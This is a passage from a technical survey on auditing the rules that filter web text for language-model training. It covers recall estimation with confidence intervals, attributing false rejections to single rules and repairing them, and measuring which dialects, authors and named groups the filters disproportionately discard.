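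Small samples bias the recall estimate. Webber describes a search that retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 others among 100,000 unretrieved documents, so its true recall is 25%. If assessors label 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, the estimates average 31%. In nearly one sample in twenty, they find no missed documents and estimate recall at 100%.

Webber tested nine ways of calculating a 95% interval for recall on simulated searches. The neutral simulations covered a wide range of conditions. The legal ones used collections of at least 500,000 documents with few relevant ones, and the small ones used collections of up to 10,000 documents where the samples were a large part of the total. The table shows how often four of the methods produced an interval that contained the true recall. Ideally, every figure would be 95%.

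| Method | Neutral | Legal | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all good items found as one unweighted sample | 90% | 70% | 93% |
| Delta method | 94% | 86% | 93% |
| Delta method, adding one good and one bad item to each sample | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Beta-binomial with a half prior | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The delta method averaged 94% coverage in the neutral simulations, but its coverage was very poor in some of them, mostly where relevant documents were rare among those the search had missed. An auditor can't tell from the sample whether the pool is one of these cases, so Webber recommends the beta-binomial with a half prior, which was reliable throughout. Two other versions of the beta-binomial had the same average coverage, but one tended to understate recall and the other to overstate it.

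The recommended method works by simulation:

1. For each set or stratum, add half a good item and half a bad item to the annotators' counts.
2. Use those counts to draw a random but plausible total of good items for each set or stratum.
3. Calculate recall from the totals.
4. Repeat this 40,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Webber's computer took about a twentieth of a second to do this. In the running example, suppose annotators find 29 good pages among the 98 from the blocklist stratum, 2 among the 212 from the length stratum and 23 among the 290 from the punctuation stratum. The interval is then about 77% to 85.5%, slightly lower than the delta method's 77.6% to 86.0%. The difference is too small to matter here because the annotators found 54 good discards.

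The choice of method mattered much more in the TREC Legal Track, a series of public tests of legal search systems. For one system in 2009, with an estimated recall of 77.8%, the delta method gives an interval from 48.5% to 107%, and the beta-binomial method gives one from 45.1% to 92.8%. For another search, the delta method gives a narrow interval, from 83.2% to 89.7%, while the beta-binomial interval is much wider, from 62.3% to 88.1%. Webber attributes such differences to the largest stratum, the documents that no system had retrieved, where assessors had found few or no relevant documents.

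Webber's intervals are designed to be right 95% of the time on average across different pools. An auditor who must promise a minimum recall may want a guarantee that holds for every pool, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari provide one. The simplest way to build such a guarantee is to combine a lower limit for G₁ with an upper limit for G₀, each with at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong. If the 600 discards were a simple random sample with 30 good pages, the limits would be about 173,300 good pages kept and 56,500 discarded, which guarantees a recall of at least about 75%. *SemReuse* (2026) uses exact limits of this kind to guarantee a minimum recall when a database reuses the stored results of earlier searches.

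The guaranteed minimum is slightly looser than the delta method's lower end, which would be 76.6% for the same labels. That seems acceptable if someone will rely on the minimum, but Webber's interval is more informative for routine monitoring.

### Lessons from legal document review

Lawyers who search a company's records for evidence sometimes have to defend their recall in court. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) accuse vendors and commentators in this field of having "grossly exaggerated" the precision of sampling. They object to phrases such as "a margin of error of ±2% at a 95% confidence level" when the vendor simply has a random sample of 2,400 documents. With ±5%, the same phrase describes a sample of 385.

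Those margins apply to a share of the whole sample, such as the proportion of all documents that are relevant, and not to recall. Grossman and Cormack say the true margin on recall is several times larger, and the arithmetic supports them. If 1% of a pool is good and recall is 81.8%, a random sample of 2,400 contains about 24 good items, and the margin on recall is about 15 points instead of 2. A sample of 385 would contain about four good items.

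Yang and colleagues describe a related habit, "an odd fixation on the number 2399". That many labels are enough to estimate elusion (the false-omission rate) to within two percentage points. But if the discard set makes up 80% of this 1% pool, elusion is only 0.23%, so an estimate with a two-point margin is of little use for calculating recall.

Grossman and Cormack argue that recall is suitable for comparing search methods under identical conditions, not for judging a single job. They think a sample might expose a major failure but can't guarantee that the job succeeded. This seems fair for litigation, where relevant documents are often rare, but too pessimistic for many pools of training data. *RARE* could estimate recall to within about four points from 240 labels because good items were common on both sides of the filter. Webber argues that publishing intervals is even more important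 when they are very wide.

Disagreement between annotators lowers measured recall. Grossman and Cormack estimate that an expert who reviewed an entire collection would score only about 65% on both recall and precision when measured against a second expert's labels.

They also criticise vendors for reporting the recall of one stage as if it covered the whole process. If a keyword search keeps 70% of the relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those and human reviewers keep 75% of what remains, overall recall is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. Losses compound the same way in a curation pipeline. If the rules in the running example have a recall of 81.8%, and a quality model then keeps 85% of the good pages that reach it, 69.5% of the pool's good pages end up in the training data.

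*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a model to find mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports. The model's sensitivity is 99.9%, but only among reports that an initial screen had already selected. The study properly accounts for this by estimating separately what the screen missed and adding it to the total.

An honest audit report should therefore give the counts, describe how the auditor drew the samples, and make clear which stage the recall figure covers. For the running example, it could read as follows:

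The rules kept 200,000 of 1,000,000 pages. Annotators who could not see the rules' verdicts labelled 400 random kept pages and found 360 good ones. They also labelled random samples from three strata of discards and found good pages in 29 of 98 blocklist discards, 2 of 212 length discards and 23 of 290 punctuation discards. Weighting each sample by its group's share of the pool gives a recall of about 82%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 85.5% by the beta-binomial method. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for annotators' mistakes, and the estimate covers only the rules, not the later deduplication and quality scoring.

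## Tracing false rejections to single rules and repairing them

The blocklist discarded about 15,000 good pages, but dropping it wouldn't bring back all of them, because some also fail other rules.

### Three ways to count a rule's rejects

An auditor can count the pages that a rule is the first to reject, all the pages it rejects, or the pages that only it rejects. Suppose the rules run in the order blocklist, length, punctuation. The blocklist is the first to reject 15,000 good pages, and 6,000 of those also fail the punctuation rule. The length rule is the first to reject another 5,000 good pages, and 1,000 of those also fail the punctuation rule. No good page fails both the blocklist and the length rule.

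| Rule | Good pages it rejects first | Good pages it rejects at all | Good pages only it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 15,000 | 15,000 | 9,000 |
| Length | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Punctuation | 20,000 | 27,000 | 20,000 |
| Sum | 40,000 | 47,000 | 33,000 |

The first column adds up to the true loss of 40,000, but its entries depend on the order in which the rules run. If the punctuation rule ran first, its entry would rise to 27,000 and the blocklist's would fall to 9,000. The second column doesn't depend on the order, but it counts 7,000 pages twice. The last column leaves out those 7,000 pages because dropping only one rule wouldn't bring them back.

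Only the last column predicts what happens when a developer drops a single rule, but its entries can't be added up to predict the effect of dropping several. Dropping both the blocklist and the punctuation rule would bring back 35,000 good pages, 6,000 more than their two entries combined.

*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports counts for two filters on test questions about images. One filter removed questions that every model answered correctly, and the other removed questions that models could mostly answer without the image. Together they removed 115,916 of 386,324 questions, and 11,247 of those failed both. In the largest set of questions, 19,983 failed the first filter, but dropping it would bring back only 16,123 because the other 3,860 also failed the second.

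Published breakdowns often count each rejected item only under the first rule that rejected it. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), which filters the steps in language models' written reasoning, says it does this so that the columns add up. The paper attributes 94% to 99% of the steps flagged in its second pass to one check, but some of those steps may have failed other checks too.

The order of the rules can greatly affect how much each one removes. Ettinger and colleagues note that Olmo 3's rules give the same final result in any order, so they ran the slowest one, the English filter, last. It removed about 2.5% of the documents in the pool. In the *FLUX* pipeline, language identification ran before the Gopher rules and removed 81% of all tokens. The pools and units differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the order. For example, a Chinese page has few spaces, so a word-count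 rule may reject it as too short before the language filter runs.

Which rule appears to discard the most data also depends on whether one counts documents or tokens. In *FLUX*, the minimum word count accounts for 71% of the documents but only 8% of the tokens that the Gopher rules removed.

Rules with low correlation can still reject many of the same documents. *Dolma* (2024), which describes a three-trillion-token corpus, reports generally low correlations between its filters and concludes that they remove fairly different documents. But if a punctuation rule rejected 60% of all pages and had no correlation with a blocklist, it would still reject about 60% of the pages the blocklist rejects.

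To find the pages that only one rule rejects, the pipeline has to run every rule on every page instead of stopping at the first failure. On a very large pool, a random sample of pages is enough. If the pipeline edits text between rules, the order of the steps can change which pages survive. *CDR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-cleaning recipes in which order matters, runs its filters on every intermediate version of the text.

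### The price of dropping a rule

Dropping the blocklist in the example would bring back 9,000 good pages and raise recall from 81.8% to 85.9% (189,000/220,000), but it would also bring back bad pages. The blocklist is the first rule to reject 35,000 bad pages. If 26,000 of them pass every other rule, the kept set would grow to 235,000 pages and precision would fall from 90% to 80.4%.

With these figures, developers can discuss whether recovering 9,000 good pages is worth admitting 26,000 bad ones, and whether another change would recover good pages while admitting fewer bad ones. Without them, one developer might complain that the blocklist deletes medical pages while another replies that it keeps out pornography, and both could be right.

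| Change | Good pages returned | Bad pages returned | Bad per good | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt medical pages from the blocklist | 1,800 | 740 | 0.4 | 82.6% | 89.8% |
| Drop the blocklist | 9,000 | 26,000 | 2.9 | 85.9% | 80.4% |
| Lower the minimum length to 30 words | 4,000 | up to 46,000 | up to 11.5 | 83.6% | at least 73.6% |
| Drop the punctuation rule | 20,000 | 230,000 | 11.5 | 90.9% | 44.4% |

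The first row uses the 4,000 pages with medical terms that the blocklist discarded in the earlier example, 75% of which are good. It assumes that these pages fail other rules as often as the blocklist's other rejects do. The third row assumes that the 4,000 good pages of at least 30 words fail no other rule.

If the developers value a good page at v and the harm from a bad page at c, dropping the blocklist is worthwhile when 9,000v exceeds 26,000c, or when v is more than about 2.9 times c. Nobody will know v and c exactly, but the developers may still agree on whether v/c is above 2.9. The kind of bad page matters, since a page of pornography may do more harm than a page of menus.

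Later stages of the pipeline also affect how many bad pages reach the training data when a rule is loosened. If a quality model removes 80% of the bad pages and keeps 85% of the good ones, only 5,200 of the returning bad pages would reach the training data, along with 7,650 good ones. Li and colleagues rely on such a model after their loosened rules. It scores each document's writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and they discard any document that scores too low on any one of these.

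The auditor can estimate these figures from the existing labels if the log includes every rule's verdict. Of the 98 labelled blocklist discards, about 69 would have failed only the blocklist, and about 18 of those would be good. The number of good pages that would return is then between about 5,500 and 12,800. This range is enough to show that the gain is smaller than 15,000, but the team may want more labels before deciding.

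### OpenCoder's method of tuning rules

In *OpenCoder*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tuned the thresholds of their rules using the files that only one rule rejected. They used more than 130 rules to filter code in 607 programming languages. One rule, for example, rejects files in which over 40% of lines contain an "assert" statement, because such files are often repetitive tests.

They first computed every rule's score for every file and stored the scores separately from the decision to keep or reject, so they could try other thresholds without recomputing the scores. After setting rough thresholds for all the rules, they took each rule in turn and looked only at files that triggered no other rule. They checked whether the files removed at different thresholds were the ones the rule was meant to remove. They then dropped the rules that didn't help and chose the best threshold for each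 of the others.

They then ran all the rules again and used a language model to measure how predictable the remaining files were. They read the most and least predictable ones, since very predictable files may contain little worth learning and very unpredictable ones may be noise. They used what they found to set new rules or thresholds, and repeated the process until they were satisfied. They also recommend running the rules as late in the pipeline as possible, so that changing a rule doesn't mean repeating many later steps.

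Reading the pages that only one rule rejects is a good way to judge that rule, but it can miss a fault that two rules share. If two rules both reject poetry, few poems will be among the pages that only one of them rejects, and both rules will look harmless. If the two rules were identical, neither would reject any page alone. An auditor should therefore also read a sample of pages that fail exactly two rules, starting with the most common pairs.

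An audit's result also depends on which of a rule's rejects it examines. Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Fine PT-PT Web*, built a corpus of European Portuguese from Portugal's web archive and examined 10,000 documents removed by each group of rules, picking the worst by each rule's own measure. For two of the three groups, the removed documents were harder for language models to predict than the final corpus, and the team took this as confirmation that these rules remove low-quality text. Because the sample contained only the worst cases, it provides little evidence about pages that narrowly failed.

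### Nemotron-CC's exemption for highly rated text

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) kept its filtering rules but exempted text that a quality classifier rated highly. The NVIDIA team needed web text for training runs of around 15 trillion tokens, and earlier corpora had discarded too much to supply that many without heavy repetition.

They first measured what the usual filters removed from 13 snapshots of Common Crawl. The filters were rules from C4 and Gopher, followed by a perplexity filter, which removes text that a simple language model trained on Wikipedia and books predicts poorly.

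| | All tokens | Tokens rated high quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,804 billion | 127 billion |
| After filtering | 1,380 billion | 104 billion |
| Share removed | 23.5% | 18.1% |

The filters removed 23.5% of all tokens and 18.1% of the highly rated ones. Deleting the same amount of text at random would have removed about 23.5% of the highly rated tokens, so by this standard the filters did only slightly better than chance. They raised the share of highly rated text from 7.0% to 7.5%.

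The ratings, however, came from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, not from people. The classifier learned from a language model's ratings and scores pages by their educational value. A well-written film review might score low, and the rules weren't designed to find educational text. The 18.1% is therefore the rate at which the filters and the classifier disagreed about educational text, not a false-rejection rate against gold labels.

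A different classifier could have given a very different figure. On one snapshot, Su and colleagues compared this classifier with the one used for DCLM. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated high quality, only 10.1% were rated high quality by both. Human labels on a few hundred of the removed documents would have shown how much of the disputed text was worth keeping.

Su and colleagues also trained four eight-billion-parameter models on one trillion tokens each, using different filters and programs for extracting text from web pages. MMLU is a test of exam-style questions in many subjects.

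| Extractor and filtering | MMLU | Average of eight other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trafilatura, all text filtered | 55.4 | 60.6 |
| Justext, all text filtered | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| Justext, no text filtered | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| Justext, highly rated text exempt | 57.5 | 60.6 |

With the same extractor, the model trained with the exemption scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU than the one trained with everything filtered, and 0.3 points lower on the other tests. Each setting was run only once, so the smaller differences may be noise. The MMLU gain is what one would expect from bringing back educational text, and it supports the exemption for a developer who wants that kind of text. The runs don't show which rule was at fault.

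NVIDIA seems to have kept the exemption. *Nemotron-H* (2025) exempts the top two of five quality levels from the filters. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) use the same method on newer English web pages. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reuses the Nano data mixture, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adapts it, and neither describes any change to the web filters. Other developers have inherited the exemption by training on NVIDIA's data, as *daVinci-LLM* (2026) did with about 4.28 trillion tokens of it.

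The later reports also show where an exemption can fail. The Nano 2 team had no reliable quality classifier for its 15 other languages, so it applied the rules to all that text and switched off the ones that wrongly rejected too much in some languages. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA translated foreign-language pages into English and found during training that the classifiers gave high scores to some advertisements and everyday conversations. An extra language-model check removed about 10.6% of the tokens from the released version, and test scores rose slightly.

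An exemption may also recover very few documents. When Vinagre and colleagues tried one on their Portuguese pages, they kept only 0.4% more documents and decided it wasn't worth the computing time. Their test collection was mostly news and government pages, and they used a different classifier, so their result doesn't contradict NVIDIA's. But it's a good reason to measure the gain on one's own data before adopting an exemption.

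### Choosing a repair

The best repair depends on why the rule makes its mistakes.

| Repair | Most useful when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold | good pages narrowly fail | bad pages that narrowly fail return too |
| Exemption | the good pages are of a recognisable kind | mistakes in recognising them go unchecked |
| Deleting lines instead of documents | good text sits among clutter | some good lines go too, and later rules measure different text |
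| Keeping a random share of rejects | nobody can tell the good rejects from the bad | good and bad pages return in the same proportions |
| Demotion to a flag | the rule measures the wrong thing | someone must still decide what to do with flagged pages |

Loosening a rule's threshold is the simplest repair, and it can keep a lot of text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) replaced C4's punctuation test with a looser one that removed about 10% of tokens instead of 30%. But loosening doesn't help much when the best rejected pages are far from the threshold, as with programming tutorials full of curly brackets.

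Deleting lines before filtering can save more documents. Vinagre and colleagues removed lines with fewer than ten letters and lines repeated within a document before running their rules. In their test collection, this raised the number of documents kept from 9.19 million to 10.94 million, a gain of 19%. Deleting only the short lines raised it to 9.92 million. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites made up mostly of machine-generated text, similarly uses a punctuation rule to clean pages but not to reject them, because footers and other clutter had caused the rule to reject many valid texts. It then applies the Gopher rules to the cleaned pages.

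Vinagre and colleagues argue that the extra 1.75 million documents don't lower quality because they pass the same rules as all the others. That argument is weak because deleting repeated lines also removes the repetition that some of those rules measure. A spam page that repeats one sentence 50 times may pass once 49 copies are gone. The extra documents may well be mostly good, but only labels could confirm it. Deleting lines can also damage good pages. The team also tried stripping leftover HTML tags, but stopped when it found that many belonged to tutorials about HTML.

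Keeping a random share of a rule's rejects prevents any kind of text from disappearing completely, which is useful if a model learns more from its first thousand pages in a dialect than from its tenth thousand. It also gives developers a regular reason to look at what the rule rejects. However, it brings back good and bad pages in the same ratio as dropping the rule. If the pipeline kept 10% of the pages that only the blocklist rejects, about 900 good pages and 2,600 bad ones would return.

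Demoting a rule to a flag, which removes nothing, suits rules like Tu's that measured coherence instead of correctness. No threshold could have repaired those rules, but a flag can still help someone decide which items to read first. OpenCoder's stored scores work similarly until the final filtering step, and another team can later apply different thresholds to them.

### Checking the repair and auditing again

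As with a tuned threshold, the auditor has to score a repaired rule on fresh labels. An exemption written to fit the 29 good blocklist discards in the sample would have perfect recall on those pages and probably much lower recall on others. *OmniCorpus* (2024), which describes a corpus of web pages with images, reports repeated rounds of writing rules, testing them against human labels and keeping those that did well. This process produced nearly 30 rules for English and 40 for Chinese. If every round reused the same labels, some of those rules may have survived by luck.

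Repairing one rule also changes how many good pages the other rules reject on their own. Once the developer removes the blocklist, the 6,000 good pages that failed both it and the punctuation rule fail only the punctuation rule. Dropping the punctuation rule would then restore 26,000 good pages instead of 20,000, so the old table is no longer reliable for deciding what to change next.

The fresh sample can be small if the repair changes only verdicts. The auditor can compare the old and new verdicts on every page and label a random sample of the pages whose verdicts changed. For the 35,000 pages that removing the blocklist would restore, 200 labels would be enough to estimate the share of good pages to within about six percentage points. A repair that deletes lines requires a wider sample, because a page can keep the same verdict and still lose half its text.

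A new text extractor calls for a new audit, even if the rules haven't changed. An extractor that includes more menus and captions produces more short lines without punctuation, so the same web page may pass with one extractor and fail with another. After applying the same filters, Su and colleagues had 994 billion tokens from Trafilatura and 1,380 billion from Justext. They didn't report how many tokens Trafilatura produced before filtering, so their 18.1% loss applies only to Justext.

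*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) describes testing filters on web pages collected to train a cybersecurity model. The developers drew 1,000 random documents from the raw data, had a language model label them for quality and relevance, and ran each filter on them separately. The filters excluded some pages from important sources, including CVE and MITRE ATT&CK, two standard references on software flaws and methods of attack. The developers then dropped most of their hand-written rules. The labels came from a model, and testing the filters separately doesn't show which pages only one of them rejects. Still, 1,000 documents were enough to show that the filters could have removed some of the most useful pages in the collection.

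Between audits, developers can easily track the share of pages that each rule rejects, separately for each source and extractor. A sudden change is a warning that the rule needs checking. Developers learn less from a steady share, because it doesn't show how many of the rejected pages are good.

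## Whose text the rules discard

Rules can have a recall of 82% for the whole pool but only 60% for one dialect, because a small group of pages barely affects the total. Researchers who look for such losses usually compare how much of each group's text the rules remove, which is easy to count but doesn't show whether the rules make more mistakes on one group than on another.

### Removal rates and false-rejection rates

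Suppose the pool contains 10,000 pages in each of three dialects, A, B and C, and the same rules run on all of them.

| | Dialect A | Dialect B | Dialect C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good pages | 8,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Good pages discarded | 800 | 400 | 2,400 |
| Bad pages discarded | 1,800 | 5,400 | 200 |
| Removal rate | 26% | 58% | 26% |
| False-rejection rate among good pages | 10% | 10% | 30% |
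| Share of discards that are good | 31% | 7% | 92% |

The rules remove more than twice as much of dialect B as of dialect A, but only because more of B's pages are bad. In both dialects, they discard 10% of the good pages and 90% of the bad ones. The rules remove the same share of pages from dialect C as from A, but they discard three times as many good pages from C.

If q is the share of a group's pages that are good, r the false-rejection rate and b the share of bad pages that the rules discard, then

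removal rate = q × r + (1 − q) × b

Two groups can have different removal rates because they differ in any of these three quantities, but only r measures the loss of good pages. The share of discarded pages that are good is no better than the removal rate for comparing groups, since it is 31% for A and 7% for B even though the rules treat them identically.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) draws the same distinction for predictions about people. Demographic parity requires a predictor to give positive verdicts at the same rate in every group. Equalized odds requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be the same in every group, so the rate of positive verdicts can differ only if the true answers do. A rule that made no mistakes would satisfy equalized odds but would fail demographic parity if one group had a larger share of bad pages than another.

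To measure r, an auditor needs gold labels for each group from both the kept and discard sets. Each small group, such as the 0.07% of C4's documents that an automatic tool classed as African American English, needs its own stratum with a minimum number of labels.

### The audit of C4's blocklist

The best-known study of whose text a rule discards is the 2021 audit of C4, in which Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus with a version built without its blocklist. That version had about 30 million more documents, which had passed every other rule and were rejected only by the blocklist. The list came from a search engine, which used it to keep "bad" words out of its autocomplete suggestions.

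The team drew 100,000 of these documents at random and used software to sort them into 50 clusters by the words they contained. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming or infant care.

The clusters show that the blocklist removed a lot of text on harmless subjects, but not how much of that text was worth keeping, so 69% isn't its false-omission rate. C4's developers also wanted the list to remove hateful text, and some of the clusters corresponded to hate speech. A cluster's main keywords don't describe every document in it. A cluster about medicine may include advertisements for pills, and a sexual one may include sex education.

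Dodge and colleagues also searched for 22 kinds of words that refer to people's gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. For each kind, they measured how much more often the blocklist rejected documents containing those words than would be expected by chance. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest association with removal. The team then read a random sample of 50 discarded documents for each of two words, and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

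These are the audit's only human judgments of discarded documents, and there are few of them. If the team read 50 documents for each word, the percentages represent 11 documents for "lesbian" and 18 for "gay". The 95% intervals would then be about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay", so the difference between the two words could easily be due to chance.

The percentages are also shares of the discarded documents, so they don't show what share of the good documents in the pool the blocklist rejected. Suppose the blocklist discarded 10,000 documents mentioning "gay", of which 3,600 were inoffensive. If C4 kept another 100,000 good documents with that word, the false-rejection rate would be 3.5%. If it kept only 5,000, the rate would be 42%. The team reports no similar check of discarded documents that mention "heterosexual", so there is nothing to compare either figure with.

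The audit found that the blocklist removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English and 7.2% for the remaining category. Part of this gap probably comes from false rejections, because the list contains a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and that is less offensive from them than from a white speaker. But nobody labelled the documents in each dialect as good or bad, so the audit can't show how much of the gap comes from mistakes.

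### What the dialect labels measured

Dodge and colleagues labeled documents by variety of English instead of trying to identify who wrote them, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable. They used a tool that estimates how likely a text is to belong to each of four varieties, and assigned each document to the most likely one. The tool's developers had trained it on 60 million tweets, using the tweets' locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. Web pages are longer than tweets and often aren't conversational, so the labels needed checking.

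Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) checked the tool's dialect labels in *Data Caricatures*. Three native speakers of African American English, all trained in linguistics or computational linguistics, read about a thousand C4 texts that the tool had assigned to their dialect and recorded whether each text had recognisable features of it.

| Tool's probability that the text is African American English | C4 documents | Share in which speakers found features of the dialect |
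|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 60% to 70% | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 70% to 80% | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 80% to 90% | 922 | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 120 | 23.0% |

The speakers found no such features in most of the texts, and they tended to agree with the tool least where its confidence was highest. Many of the texts were lists of search terms and names of musicians such as Lil Wayne.

Weighting each row by its number of documents gives an average of about 42%. If that share held for everything the tool classed as African American English, the blocklist's 42% removal rate would be compatible with any removal rate for genuine dialect text, from 0% (if the blocklist removed 72% of the mislabelled documents) to 100% (if it removed none of them). Both extremes are implausible, but lists of rap songs may well contain more blocklisted words than ordinary writing in the dialect does. Most of the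 documents that the tool assigned to the dialect had a probability below 50%, a range that the speakers' published results don't cover.

Other results from Deas and colleagues support the audit's general finding. They counted 447,032 documents without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a removal rate of 37%. This is close to the original 42%, but it relies on the same tool. They also used separate software to look for 17 grammatical features, such as the missing "is" in "he running". All 17 became less common after the blocklist ran, which suggests that it removed genuine dialect text and not only lists of musicians.

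Guessing group membership can distort a comparison even when the guesses are fairly good. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and Mao (2018) guessed mortgage applicants' race from their locations. Assigning people to a group when the estimated probability passed a threshold generally exaggerated the gap between groups, by an amount that varied a lot with the threshold. Their alternative, counting each person in proportion to the probability, tended to understate the gap. Applied to documents, this method would count one with a 60% probability of being in a dialect as 0.6 of a document in that group.

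An auditor could calculate the gap both ways and treat the two answers as a rough range. But the second method needs calibrated probabilities, and the dialect tool's probabilities aren't calibrated on web pages. To correct for this, speakers could check a random sample from each probability band, separately for kept and discarded pages. The auditor could then replace the tool's probabilities with the share of each sample that speakers judged to be in the dialect.

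### Grouping websites by what their owners wrote

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected website owners' self-descriptions from the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language sites in Common Crawl. They used these descriptions to group the sites by topic, by location and by whether they belonged to an individual or an organisation, and to extract individuals' occupations and other roles. They then ran ten filters, including the Gopher rules, on one other randomly chosen page from each site.

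| Grouping | Low removal rate under the Gopher rules | High removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | law, 19% | fashion, 47% |
| Role | counsellor, 16% | jewellery designer, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |
| Owner | individual, 25.9% | organisation, 28.3% |

The breakdown by rule explains much of the gap between topics. In the fashion cluster, 33% of pages failed the length test, 25% failed a repetition test and 20% had too few common words. The figures for the legal cluster were 13%, 9% and 5%. The few pages the team read from heavily filtered clusters listed product names or specifications, and the original pages had probably relied on pictures.

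The rules may have correctly discarded most of these pages, but they probably also discarded some short, useful ones, such as a 45-word explanation of how to measure a ring size. The study included no labels that would distinguish the useful pages from the rest.

Individuals did better than organisations under all ten filters, and under nearly all of them even when the team compared sites on the same topic. The team had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors and the filters might penalise informal English. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, with more symbols and fewer of the common words that the Gopher rules require. Those rules count words and symbols, so a chatty blog does well under them. The gap is small, at 2.4 percentage points, but auditors who choose groups only from existing ideas about who is disadvantaged could miss it.

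Differences between regions are harder to interpret because regions also differ in what people write about. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Topic could explain some of that gap, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in one cluster about manufacturing equipment, which most language filters gave low scores. But after Lucy and colleagues accounted for topic and page length, Asian sites still had the lowest scores for being in English. Some pages contained a second language, and the filters also misclassified English paragraphs full of foreign names as other languages. Good pages are lost whether or not topic explains a gap, but an auditor should check because the answer affects how to repair the rule.

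An advantage of self-descriptions is that the site owners chose what to say. The team left out race and gender because people seldom state them on these pages and guessing would risk errors. However, the method misses sites without a description, and the software that interprets the descriptions can make mistakes. Its country labels, for example, were right for about 91% of sites.

### Counting the people a text mentions

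A third approach looks at who is mentioned in the text, rather than at its dialect or author. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) found names in five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents, and linked them to a database of 10.8 million people drawn mainly from Wikidata. This gave them the gender and origin of the people in about 128,000 mentions per sample. They applied seven filters and counted how many mentions each one removed. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

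| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
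| Quality classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. The other word list and the toxicity classifiers also mostly removed a larger share of the mentions of women, though the difference was often very small. The quality classifiers removed a larger share of the mentions of men.

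Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering for harmful content makes women more underrepresented. The first five rows fit this conclusion, but a pipeline may also use quality classifiers, which removed far more text. If the blocklist and the Wikipedia-trained classifier worked independently, using both would remove about 17.1% of mentions of Western men and 16.4% of mentions of Western women. A gap from one rule can therefore disappear or reverse by the end of the pipeline, so an auditor should calculate each group's removal rate for the whole set of rules as well as for each rule.

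Nobody judged whether these removals were wrong, but the study offers some hints. The most common matches for the Hatebase list included "married to", which can hardly be a reliable sign of hatred. The most common match for C4's blocklist was "dick". The sentences were chosen because they name a person, so some of those matches are surely men called Dick. On the other hand, the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, which wasn't one of their five most common occupations in the unfiltered text. Many of those sentences may be what the developers wanted to remove.

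The database also names people well known enough to have an entry in Wikidata or Wikipedia, where Western men are overrepresented. The results may not apply to private people, or to text about women that doesn't name anyone.

A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether they would remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. They agreed on 85% of their verdicts, with a kappa of 0.46. The team deliberately included extra sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the 88.5% figure can't be applied to everything the filters discard. The study also doesn't break the verdicts down by group, so it can't be used to compare false rejections between groups.

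The study calculated its rates for groups only on sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Among those sentences, C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of the ones that mention transgender people and 48.5% of the ones that mention cisgender people. Rates calculated this way can differ even when the blocklist treats two groups the same. Suppose it flags 100 of 10,000 sentences about each group, and the other filters flag another 100 sentences about the first group and 25 about the second. The blocklist's share of flagged sentences is then 50% for the first group and 80% for the second. To compare removal rates, the denominator has to include the sentences that no filter flagged.

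### Choosing groups and finding their pages

"Whose text" can refer to the language of a page, its author or the people it discusses. A blocklist may reject a straight journalist's report on a lesbian couple's wedding and keep a lesbian gardener's notes on tomatoes. An auditor would group pages by the people they mention to find out whether models will learn about lesbians, but by author to find out whether the rules are removing lesbian writers' work. The two audits could produce different results.

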